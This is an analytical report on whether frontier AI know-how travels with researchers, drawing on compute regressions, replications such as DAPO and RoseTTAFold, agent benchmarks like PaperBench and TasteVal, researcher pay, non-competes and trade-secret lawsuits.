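Compute and talent also tend to go to the same firms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this can bias an earlier regression that assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given date. If labs with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between method quality and data, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5%. The bias can also go the other way, because a lab with better methods may need to scale up less. With a correlation of −0.5, the same progress was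 estimated at 93%.

Developer effects remove part of this bias because they absorb any advantage a company keeps throughout the period, but they miss improvements made while the company is also scaling up. If OpenAI learned a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the regression could attribute some of that learning to the extra chips.

The data also end in March 2025, just as methods were becoming more important. GPT-5, released that August, outperformed GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI attributes this to the techniques behind reasoning models, which could match a conventional model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, they found that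 frontier progress depended less on compute than they had first estimated, though compute was still the largest factor.

The company with more compute doesn't always have the better models. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, yet its models were consistently better at coding. Compute is still the best single predictor of a model's score across hundreds of models, but it is much less certain that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

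### From developers to people

Even a perfectly estimated developer effect would in one respect overstate the know-how that employees could take with them. It includes the advantage a developer gets from proprietary data, code and stronger models that can be used to train others, all of which stay behind when employees leave.

The regression could also understate how much capability travels in researchers' heads. When researchers change jobs and spread a secret to every major lab, the labs become more alike, and the regression counts the result as shared progress. Some of the 7.5-fold shared gain may have spread this way and some through papers, but the data don't show how much came from each.

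Regressions can also count researchers' skill as compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that training with large amounts of compute is a hard engineering problem that takes talented researchers, so owning the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. If a team has the skill to keep 100,000 chips working together for months, the regression counts that skill only as the operations the chips performed. The data also omit failed runs, which makes compute look more reliable than it is. Meta's Behemoth, for example, was a very large run that went badly, and the model never reached a public leaderboard because Meta never released it.

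The sample also contains less information than its size suggests. Of the 809 models, 770 came from a leaderboard and shared just 211 base models. Many were adaptations made by someone other than the base model's developer. A developer who adapts Llama gets the results of Meta's skill without hiring anyone from Meta. The small developers used as the baseline therefore already benefited from a good deal of other companies' know-how.

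### Methods that matter more at scale

A regression with a single slope assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with small experiments. They removed improvements from a modern transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the design that came before the transformer, but the measured gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold.

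The switch from LSTMs to transformers behaved differently. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its lead widened from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimated a total gain of

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size against training data for 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together for 2.6. The first two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. On these estimates, methods improved about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The rate used earlier in this report to convert lags into compute was nearly threefold a year. At the lower rate, a team two years out of date would need about 4.4 times as much compute as an up-to-date team, rather than eight times.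 At the smallest scales, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold.

Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling rule in 2022. If most of the gain comes from these two ideas, a new team can learn them by reading and benefit in proportion to the chips it has. Private know-how would then explain less of the gain.

Scale dependence can also make experience more valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at $10^{15}$ operations and improves it a thousandfold at $10^{25}$. Someone who had tried it only on small models would have no reason to think it was special. A researcher from a leading lab might remember which ideas kept improving in large runs and which stopped working. That knowledge would be much more useful to a company with a large cluster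 than to one without.

These results come from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute and includes no experiments on data quality, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of the improvement in efficiency. Companies often say little about how they prepare their data, so an experienced recruit would have more to contribute if the improvement came from better data than if it came from two published designs.

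### Copying and the cost of experiments

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by being more efficient. MiniMax and Zhipu are in roughly that position, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

Copied ideas help such a company close the gap only if they help it more than they help the leaders, which Epoch AI doubts. Leading labs read their smaller rivals' papers and inspect their open-weight models, and researchers move in both directions. Leaders can also copy one another very quickly. Epoch AI had heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after its announcement. If both sides adopt the same method, the tenfold gap remains. Even a follower who understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might need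 three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, but Epoch AI doubts that it helps enough to close a tenfold gap.

This argument is about who leads, but a government may care more about when a competitor reaches a dangerous level of capability. A company that learns a secret could reach that level sooner, even if the secret leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

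Labs also spend much more compute on research than on the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese ones.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
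| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. A recruit who remembers how an earlier employer's experiments turned out could help a company avoid repeating some of them. If a company spends a share $f$ of its research compute on final runs and can skip a share $s$ of the rest, it needs only

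$$f + (1-f)(1-s)$$

of its original budget for the same result. With OpenAI's split, skipping half of the other work would cut the total to 55%, a saving of about 1.8 times. Skipping all of it would save about ten times, but no team could do that, because it would still have to make its own data and test its own software. For MiniMax, even this unrealistic limit is 4.4 times.

Successful experiments often take little compute to repeat. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Capping compute at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or capping hardware at eight H100 chips, would still have allowed about half of them. But Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers introducing each innovation, not failures or most later tests at larger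 scale. Failed experiments rarely appear in papers, so a recruit's memory of what didn't work may be the most valuable thing they bring.

If followers could easily learn from the leaders' results, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Perhaps teams have to repeat experiments because results depend on their own data and software, so what a recruit remembers would save them little work. Or MiniMax and Zhipu may be repeating failures that someone from a leading lab could have warned them about.

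It is also unclear how far good researchers can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from AI companies' spending and got opposite answers from two statistical models. Research labour and compute were good substitutes in the basic model, but extra labour was almost useless without extra compute in the model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, an experienced recruit could improve a lab's choice of experiments but could not make up for being unable to run the large ones.

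## Attempts to rebuild published results, by people and by AI agents

A researcher who rebuilds a published result without contacting its authors gets only the knowledge they wrote down. If the rebuilt version does worse, the gap roughly measures what the authors left out. None of the laser builders Collins studied, for example, succeeded from written sources alone. But a rebuilt version can also fall short because the researcher lacks skill, data or chips, or because the original result was wrong.

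### Raff's 255 papers

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying between 2012 and 2017 to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper whose published code he had already seen. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his version confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, and by that standard he reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. This result is now mostly of historical interest because the papers predate today's language models.

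His success varied enormously with whether authors answered his questions. He contacted the authors of 50 papers and heard back about 26 of them.

| Contact with the authors | Papers | Reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 139 | 68% |
| Raff wrote and an author replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Raff wrote and nobody replied | 24 | 1 | 4% |

Raff probably wrote to authors mostly when he was stuck, so these 50 papers may have been harder to reproduce than average. If so, he usually got unstuck with an author's help and almost never without it. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, which could explain part of the difference. Raff suggests that a reply may also have encouraged him to keep trying.

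The missing information was often small. Raff later listed unclear notation, omitted steps and unstated settings that seemed minor but greatly affected the results. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational, and authors could explain it in an email if asked.

Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one. He suspected that authors left out necessary details of how they connected the machines and scheduled the work, but he didn't have enough information to check. This finding is the most relevant to frontier models, which all need very large clusters, but it is weak evidence because one person did all the work and chose papers that interested him. His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, so with more time he might have reproduced some of the papers he failed on.

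Raff deliberately avoided reading any code released with the papers, but a modern team would read it too. His results therefore understate how much a newcomer can learn from a project that publishes its code.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

The attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 are more recent and much closer to the frontier. DeepSeek had released the reasoning model's weights and a paper on its method, but not its training code or data. It had also tried the method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Other groups could start from the same weights and test their models on the same exam, so a lower score could not be due to a worse base model.

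The basic idea spread within days. A group at Berkeley got a small model to learn an arithmetic game in much the same way, for about $30 of computing. Matching DeepSeek's results was harder. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Their first implementation scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American schools, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported.

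They had used DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm. In their version, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculated an advantage for each answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Yu and colleagues added five changes one after another, which together raised the score to 50%.

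| Change, in the order added | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| First implementation | 30% | – |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit, instead of punishing them | 36% | 6 points |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% | 2 points |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% | 3 points |
| Give every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42% | 1 point |
| Skip questions that the model gets always right or always wrong | 50% | 8 points |

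For the last change, the team kept drawing questions until it had a full batch in which each question had both correct and incorrect answers. If all 16 answers to a question are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens with more questions as the model improves, so without the change it would learn less from each batch.

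A less obvious change lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster during training. A standard safeguard stops any token's probability from rising by more than 20% of its current value in one update. This barely restricts a token with a probability of 90%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. With the 20% limit, the model stopped exploring, and its answers to a question became nearly identical. Raising the limit to 28% kept the answers more varied.

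Each of these fixes fits in a sentence or two, so an employee could easily remember and repeat them. Someone who already knew them could have saved the team weeks, but not years. Yu and colleagues published their results on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. (They may have started earlier, since GRPO had been public for about a year.)

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua, concluded that DeepSeek may have left critical details out of its paper. They cited seven other works as evidence that others had run into similar trouble, although at least two of those came out before R1. DeepSeek may also have had better training data. Yu's team had to collect its own 17,000 mathematics problems, and rewrote many of them so that a program could easily check the answers.

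The final score also doesn't show that the team had found DeepSeek's own tricks, because a team that can't find out what the original researchers did may still find something else that works. Another Chinese project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, also slightly outscored DeepSeek starting from the same base model, but it used an older algorithm called PPO.

The team that rebuilt the result was experienced. ByteDance already had good models of its own, and the paper's eight supervisors included Yonghui Wu, whom ByteDance had recruited from Google, though it is unclear what he contributed. But the team did not need anyone who had worked at DeepSeek.

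They also wrote down some of the advice an experienced researcher might give a new colleague. For example, they recommended watching the length of the model's answers and the randomness of its word choices, which should rise slowly during training. They warned that a high reward in training is often a poor predictor of performance on new problems. They also released their code and data, which made it easier for the next team to work without their help.

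The DAPO experiment covered only mathematics and a model with 32 billion parameters. R1 is about 20 times larger, and training at that scale takes further skills that the experiment did not test.

### AlphaFold 2

Experts can get far in rebuilding an AI system with only an outline of it. In late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the CASP14 competition. Seven months later, according to Epoch AI, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it with a system called RoseTTAFold.

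RoseTTAFold's academic developers knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, worked directly from sets of related protein sequences and had a component that treated rotated structures consistently. They did not know its specific architecture, training objectives or other training innovations. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day that the developers published RoseTTAFold. On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold's average score was about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold's developers may also have used less compute, so missing know-how may not explain the whole ten-point gap.

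After DeepMind published the method in detail, another academic project, OpenFold, trained its own version from scratch and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy within about a year. That fits the view that the remaining gap was largely knowledge DeepMind could write down. But RoseTTAFold came from a University of Washington laboratory that had worked on protein structure for more than two decades. A team without that background would probably have got much less out of the same outline.

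### AI agents as rebuilders

AI agents make it possible to repeat such tests many times under the same conditions. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent must write its own code and run the experiments without looking at the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes, which have 8,316 items in total, and an AI judge awards partial credit. The agent also receives some clarifications of each paper, whereas Raff had to write to authors for that kind of help.

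The best agents initially scored between 21% and 26% on PaperBench. On a subset of three papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, while the best attempts by researchers with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours. The human result isn't comparable with Raff's, because Raff could take years over a paper, while PaperBench's human participants were still short of time as well as information.

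A benchmark that researchers at Meta published in June 2025 separates the value of an idea from the skill needed to use it. It uses a contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By then, the volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, an AI agent gets the training script that set one record and has to match the time of the next record. The agent's score is the share of the volunteers' speed-up that it reproduces.

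Without hints, the first agents recovered less than a fifth of the speed-up. Detailed descriptions of the volunteers' improvement helped a lot, but even the best agents still recovered less than half, and they often couldn't make the described improvement work. A memo of another lab's secrets would have been only partly useful to those agents.

These scores are badly out of date because they describe models from late 2024 and early 2025. Some of PaperBench's creators have since tested o1 and much newer models on research tasks and found that the best model released by October 2026 used experimental compute about 33 times as efficiently as o1.

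### Research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the newer test, is meant to measure the judgement that supposedly makes veterans valuable. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it measures only experiment design and interpretation. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training small language models and modelling people's preferences.

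In each task, the model or person under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code and runs them. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Because everyone uses the same coding agent, differences in programming ability should matter little. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

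To compare two attempts, the researchers take the final score of the weaker one and work out how much compute each needed to reach it:

$$M = \frac{\text{compute used by the expert}}{\text{compute used by the model}}$$

If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its speed multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

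The people Opus 5.5 outperformed included some who had worked at leading labs, which is evidence against the idea that good experimental judgement can only come from such experience. But the test leaves out much of what a veteran might know. Its tasks need only one chip and provide fast, reliable scores, whereas researchers at a frontier lab have to judge what will keep working on thousands of chips.

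In real research, people also have to judge whether their work has succeeded. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and experts might also have struggled without the scoring method, since none tried this version.

The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The models mostly did not do this, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The Glasgow physicists had learned similar caution from their Russian visitor, but a few lines of instructions might be enough to teach it to a model.

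Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions by models, and none contained a new structural idea. Most of the better ones combined published techniques. The experts' final submissions contained no new structural ideas either, and 72% of them also combined published techniques, so these results are weak evidence about how people and models differ.

Models are also learning to predict how experiments will turn out. One study gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation would allow. This ability could partly replace a veteran's memory of failed experiments, because a team can skip an experiment whose result it can predict. But these experiments were small, and models have few published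 failures at frontier scale to learn from.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals were similar to the published work in broad direction, but much less so in concrete approach. This is a reason not to read too much into TasteVal, though a proposal could be excellent without resembling anything people published.

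OpenAI has measured how agents perform in its own research organisation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may not explain the whole increase, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

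The success rate also depended on the kind of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. The 79% figure is striking because handling problems in a training run is a standard example of tacit skill, though spotting a problem doesn't include deciding how to fix it.

### Where the know-how goes

Agents could make veterans less valuable to a new company. Opus 5.5 is available to paying customers, and a well-funded startup could afford to use such models heavily. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. If Reflection's 230 employees all used that much for 250 working days, the bill would be $138 million a year, slightly less than the company pays each month for its main cluster.

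An AI agent can replace a researcher's skill more easily than their knowledge of a lab's secrets. A publicly available model can suggest sensible experiments, but it presumably can't supply a competitor's unpublished training recipe, which a former employee might know. A startup could therefore still want someone from a leading lab even if agents designed and ran most of its experiments.

Agents could also help leading labs keep their know-how when people leave. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), several teams have held office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments, but attendance has declined and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. OpenAI links these changes to agents that are good at fixing problems with its internal software.

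Researchers now often get answers they once got from colleagues from a system they cannot take with them when they leave. They may also learn less about the software when an agent fixes it for them, but they may have more time to learn about things that agents do badly. OpenAI tracked requests for help but did not measure what its researchers know, so this is only suggestive evidence that know-how is moving out of their heads.

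Leading labs also have better agents than their competitors, at least for a while, because they can use new models before releasing them. In *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink argues that early access and large budgets for running agents could reinforce each other. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow.

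More recent figures suggest that it has. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an outside assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

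A researcher who leaves such a lab takes their own experience but loses access to its unreleased models and internal tools. That loss could be large. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. A new company loses little if comparable models go on sale within weeks, but if labs keep their best agents to themselves for a year, a former employee may be much less productive outside the lab than inside it.

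The evidence that agents can replace experienced researchers is strongest for small, clearly defined experiments, because those are what the tests cover. It is much weaker for choosing a research direction or knowing which methods will work in very large training runs. OpenAI's agents still do very little high-level planning, and researchers the company interviewed criticised the agents' judgement. The researchers said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that researchers would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

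## What researchers and companies say, pay for and sue over

People who work at leading labs, or invest in them, have seen know-how move at a scale that no outside experiment can match. But many of them benefit if others believe a particular answer about how much of it researchers carry in their heads. An executive who wants the government's help against spies has a reason to describe secrets as small and easy to steal, while one who is raising money has a reason to describe the company's lead as hard to copy. Investors who back researchers gain if those researchers seem irreplaceable. Pay, employment contracts and lawsuits offer a partial check on these claims, because companies spend money on them.

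### Ideas and know-how

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described many algorithmic secrets as "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025. He was asking the US government to help protect AI companies from industrial espionage, especially by China.

That August, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, John Collison asked Amodei how an AI company can stay ahead when its staff take its secrets home every evening. Amodei accepted that some secrets were still simple enough to leak this way, but said the field increasingly depended on "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He said competitors soon discover simple ideas, such as a small change to the transformer, for themselves, while methods that are hard to engineer depend on know-how that tends to be collective and is harder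 to leak. Amodei has a commercial interest in this answer, because his company wants investors to believe its lead will last.

The two statements are compatible, because a few lines of code could save $100 million of compute and still give an advantage for only a few months. Amodei also said that leaks continued and that Anthropic limited them by telling people only what they needed to know and by retaining staff. If the most durable know-how is collective, losing one person should do little damage, but losing several members of the same team could do a lot. OpenAI had a loss of the second kind when Amodei left with six colleagues.

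In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called talent the most important thing. He recalled telling investors about three years earlier that Anthropic could do for $100 million what others needed $1 billion to do. Anthropic was less than two years old then, so its founders must have brought much of any such advantage from OpenAI. The claim was a sales pitch, and although it is close to the ninefold advantage that Mertens and colleagues estimated for Anthropic, their estimate is too uncertain to confirm it.

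### A hundred people

In early 2025, a venture capitalist who invests in AI said in Brookings' *Researchers United* that an accomplished but unnamed technologist had once estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The investor added that the number had since grown, but that very few people could extend the frontier. The article urges researchers to use their power over their employers, an argument that is more persuasive if researchers are hard to replace.

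The estimate looks too low for 2026. About ten companies have released models within roughly a year of the frontier, and 31 people co-wrote all five of DeepSeek's early papers. If each company has a similar core group, the total is about 300. The estimate could still be right if it counts only people who can direct the whole process, from preparing data to post-training.

The skills the investor calls rare are probably scarce as much for lack of opportunity as for lack of talent. One example is managing clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which people can hardly practise without access to such a cluster. More people learn to do it whenever another company builds one.

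### How much outsiders miss

Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimate in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* how much an outside researcher would gain from access to a frontier company's private information. Buck's median guess is that it would be as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff whom Buck asked gave a similar median, though this was not a proper survey.

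The estimate covers only information that helps make AI safe, whereas a person training a model would care much more about data recipes and failed experiments. But Buck and Anders also argue that companies have little "secret sauce" of any kind, because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. They acknowledge that distillation makes those developers' methods look better than they are.

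They list a few important exceptions. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, which fits Amodei's view that simple ideas don't stay exclusive for long. OpenAI's work on reasoning models was a better-kept secret. Rumours of the project, then called Q*, began in November 2023, ten months before OpenAI previewed o1. Buck heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method.

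This case gives a rough upper limit on the value of one remembered secret. DeepSeek released R1 fourteen months after those rumours began. Someone who left OpenAI in late 2023 and persuaded a competitor to try the method at scale could have saved the competitor at most about fourteen months, and probably much less, since it would still have had to build and train the model.

Buck and Anders chose to work outside the labs, which gives them a personal reason to think outsiders miss little. They are also unusually well informed. Buck talks to lab researchers all the time, and some have volunteered what seemed to be important proprietary information.

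### RAND's workshop

Security specialists worry about such conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for a workshop in May 2025. Ten met in San Francisco for two days, and the researchers consulted the other ten separately. Before the meeting, participants judged whether each attack was feasible for each of five classes of attacker. The weakest was an individual with several days and up to $1,000, and the strongest was a state operation with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion. The researchers combined these yes-or-no judgements into five-point scores and interviewed eight experts in more depth.

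Participants thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, because such leaks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Their greatest concern was human intelligence, which includes bribery, planting job candidates and drawing secrets out of people in apparently innocent conversation. They also worried about valuable insights, such as the attention mechanism, that are short enough to leak in casual talk. The researchers' scheme for classifying the discussions mentions ideas that fit into a 30-minute call and the importance of knowing what doesn't work.

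The participants knew much more about security than about building models. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, and one listed AI safety. People who protect secrets for a living may also be inclined to see leaks as serious. More importantly, the ratings measure how easily information could leak, not how much a recipient could do with it.

The workshop's conclusions are therefore compatible with Amodei's. Short secrets are easy to pass on, though competitors may soon discover them anyway. Complicated engineering takes longer to reproduce, but one person is less likely to be able to pass it on alone.

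### What companies pay

Researchers' pay rose sharply in 2025, though the companies have confirmed few of the figures. Early that year, Brookings put packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that these were not simple signing bonuses.

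According to press reports, the 24-year-old researcher Matt Deitke turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta before accepting about $250 million. Meta disputed a report that it had offered Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines up to $1.5 billion. The firmest numbers are far smaller and come from US visa filings. They show Thinking Machines paying technical staff base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000 in early 2025, but exclude shares and bonuses. In August 2026, the Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* still described enormous pay and offers that were hard to refuse, but gave no amounts.

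These prices show what an extra researcher is worth to a company that already has a huge amount of compute. If the reported $250 million is right, Deitke costs Meta $62.5 million a year. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion. If hardware is worth what it cost, the hire pays for itself by making that year's purchases more useful by

$$\frac{\$62.5 \text{ million}}{\$72 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.09\%$$

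To justify the salary, the same person would have to raise productivity by about 3.5% at Reflection, which pays $1.8 billion a year for its main cluster. A startup that spent $20 million a year on compute would have to become more than four times as productive. The same knowledge is worth much more to the company with the most chips.

A company may also pay a researcher for reasons other than knowledge, such as to gain raw ability, keep the person away from a competitor, or replace the shares they give up by leaving their employer. Amodei told employees that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers individually. He thought it unfair for someone to earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Mark Zuckerberg had picked their name. If he is right that the colleagues were equally skilled, some of the highest offers reflect chance as well as expertise.

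Researchers' preferences suggest that they don't expect to achieve much alone. Axios reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power, as well as money and influence over what gets built. Some also worry that their expertise will command such high pay for only a limited time, because AI systems will automate more of their work. Meta needed more than 50 recruits and a vast stock of chips to return to the top five.

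### Non-competes and paid leave

Some employers pay researchers not to join competitors for a set period. California law prevents this for most American lab staff, but Google DeepMind can do it in Britain. According to press reports in April 2025, its British contracts imposed paid noncompete periods of six months on some researchers and a year on some senior ones.

An employer presumably stops paying for leave when another month would protect less than it costs, so the length of the leave is a clue to how long the employer thinks a researcher's knowledge stays valuable. Readers can compare that length with the time competitors have taken to catch up.

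| Measure | Months |
|---|---|
| Buck and Anders' estimate of an insider's head start | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's preview of o1 to DeepSeek's R1 | 4 |
| Average lag of open-weight models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI | 4 |
| Average lag of Chinese models since 2023, according to Epoch AI | 7 |
| Google DeepMind's reported non-competes | 6 to 12 |

The non-competes last about as long as the longer lags, or somewhat longer, which makes sense if DeepMind mainly wants to protect secrets until competitors have caught up by other means. But the match is loose, because other considerations also affect their length. DeepMind might want longer non-competes than it gets, because English courts enforce them only if they go no further than reasonably necessary, and recruits dislike long ones. On the other hand, keeping an able researcher off the market for a year hurts a competitor even if that researcher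 knows no secrets.

After a year's leave, the training recipe a researcher remembers may be out of date, but their ability to rescue a failing run should last much longer. Six to 12 months is therefore a better estimate of how long secrets stay valuable than of how long experience does.

Hedge funds that trade by algorithm often impose longer non-competes, of a year or two. Their secrets can stay profitable as long as few others know them, whereas AI labs keep replacing their methods.

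### Trade-secret cases

A trade secret is specific information, stored or remembered, that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. General skill, knowledge and experience belong to the employee, even when gained in a previous job.

| Case | What the employee allegedly took or passed on | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Linwei Ding, formerly of Google | More than 1,000 files | Convicted by a jury in January 2026 |
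| xAI v. Xuechen Li | Files | Judge temporarily restricted Li's work in September 2025 |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and other files, and one executive's knowledge | Dismissed in June 2026 |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Confidential information from job candidates | In progress in August 2026 |

The case against Ding is the strongest, because a jury convicted him on all 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes program, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described chips and the software that runs large clusters of them, which is the kind of complicated engineering that Amodei considers hard to leak. Meanwhile, Ding was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite his indictment to illustrate the risk from former employees.

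xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that Li had copied confidential files that July, shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well. It accused Li and another engineer of taking source code or other files, and also complained about a finance executive who knew how xAI built data centres so quickly. That last complaint was partly about knowledge in someone's head.

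Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate secrets. xAI had already amended its complaint once, and Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that she did not let it amend it again. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li took anything.

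Apple's suit comes closest to a dispute about what people know. Axios reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of using internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is not a leading AI lab, so the case may have little to do with frontier models. But Apple evidently believes that candidates can give away valuable secrets just by talking.

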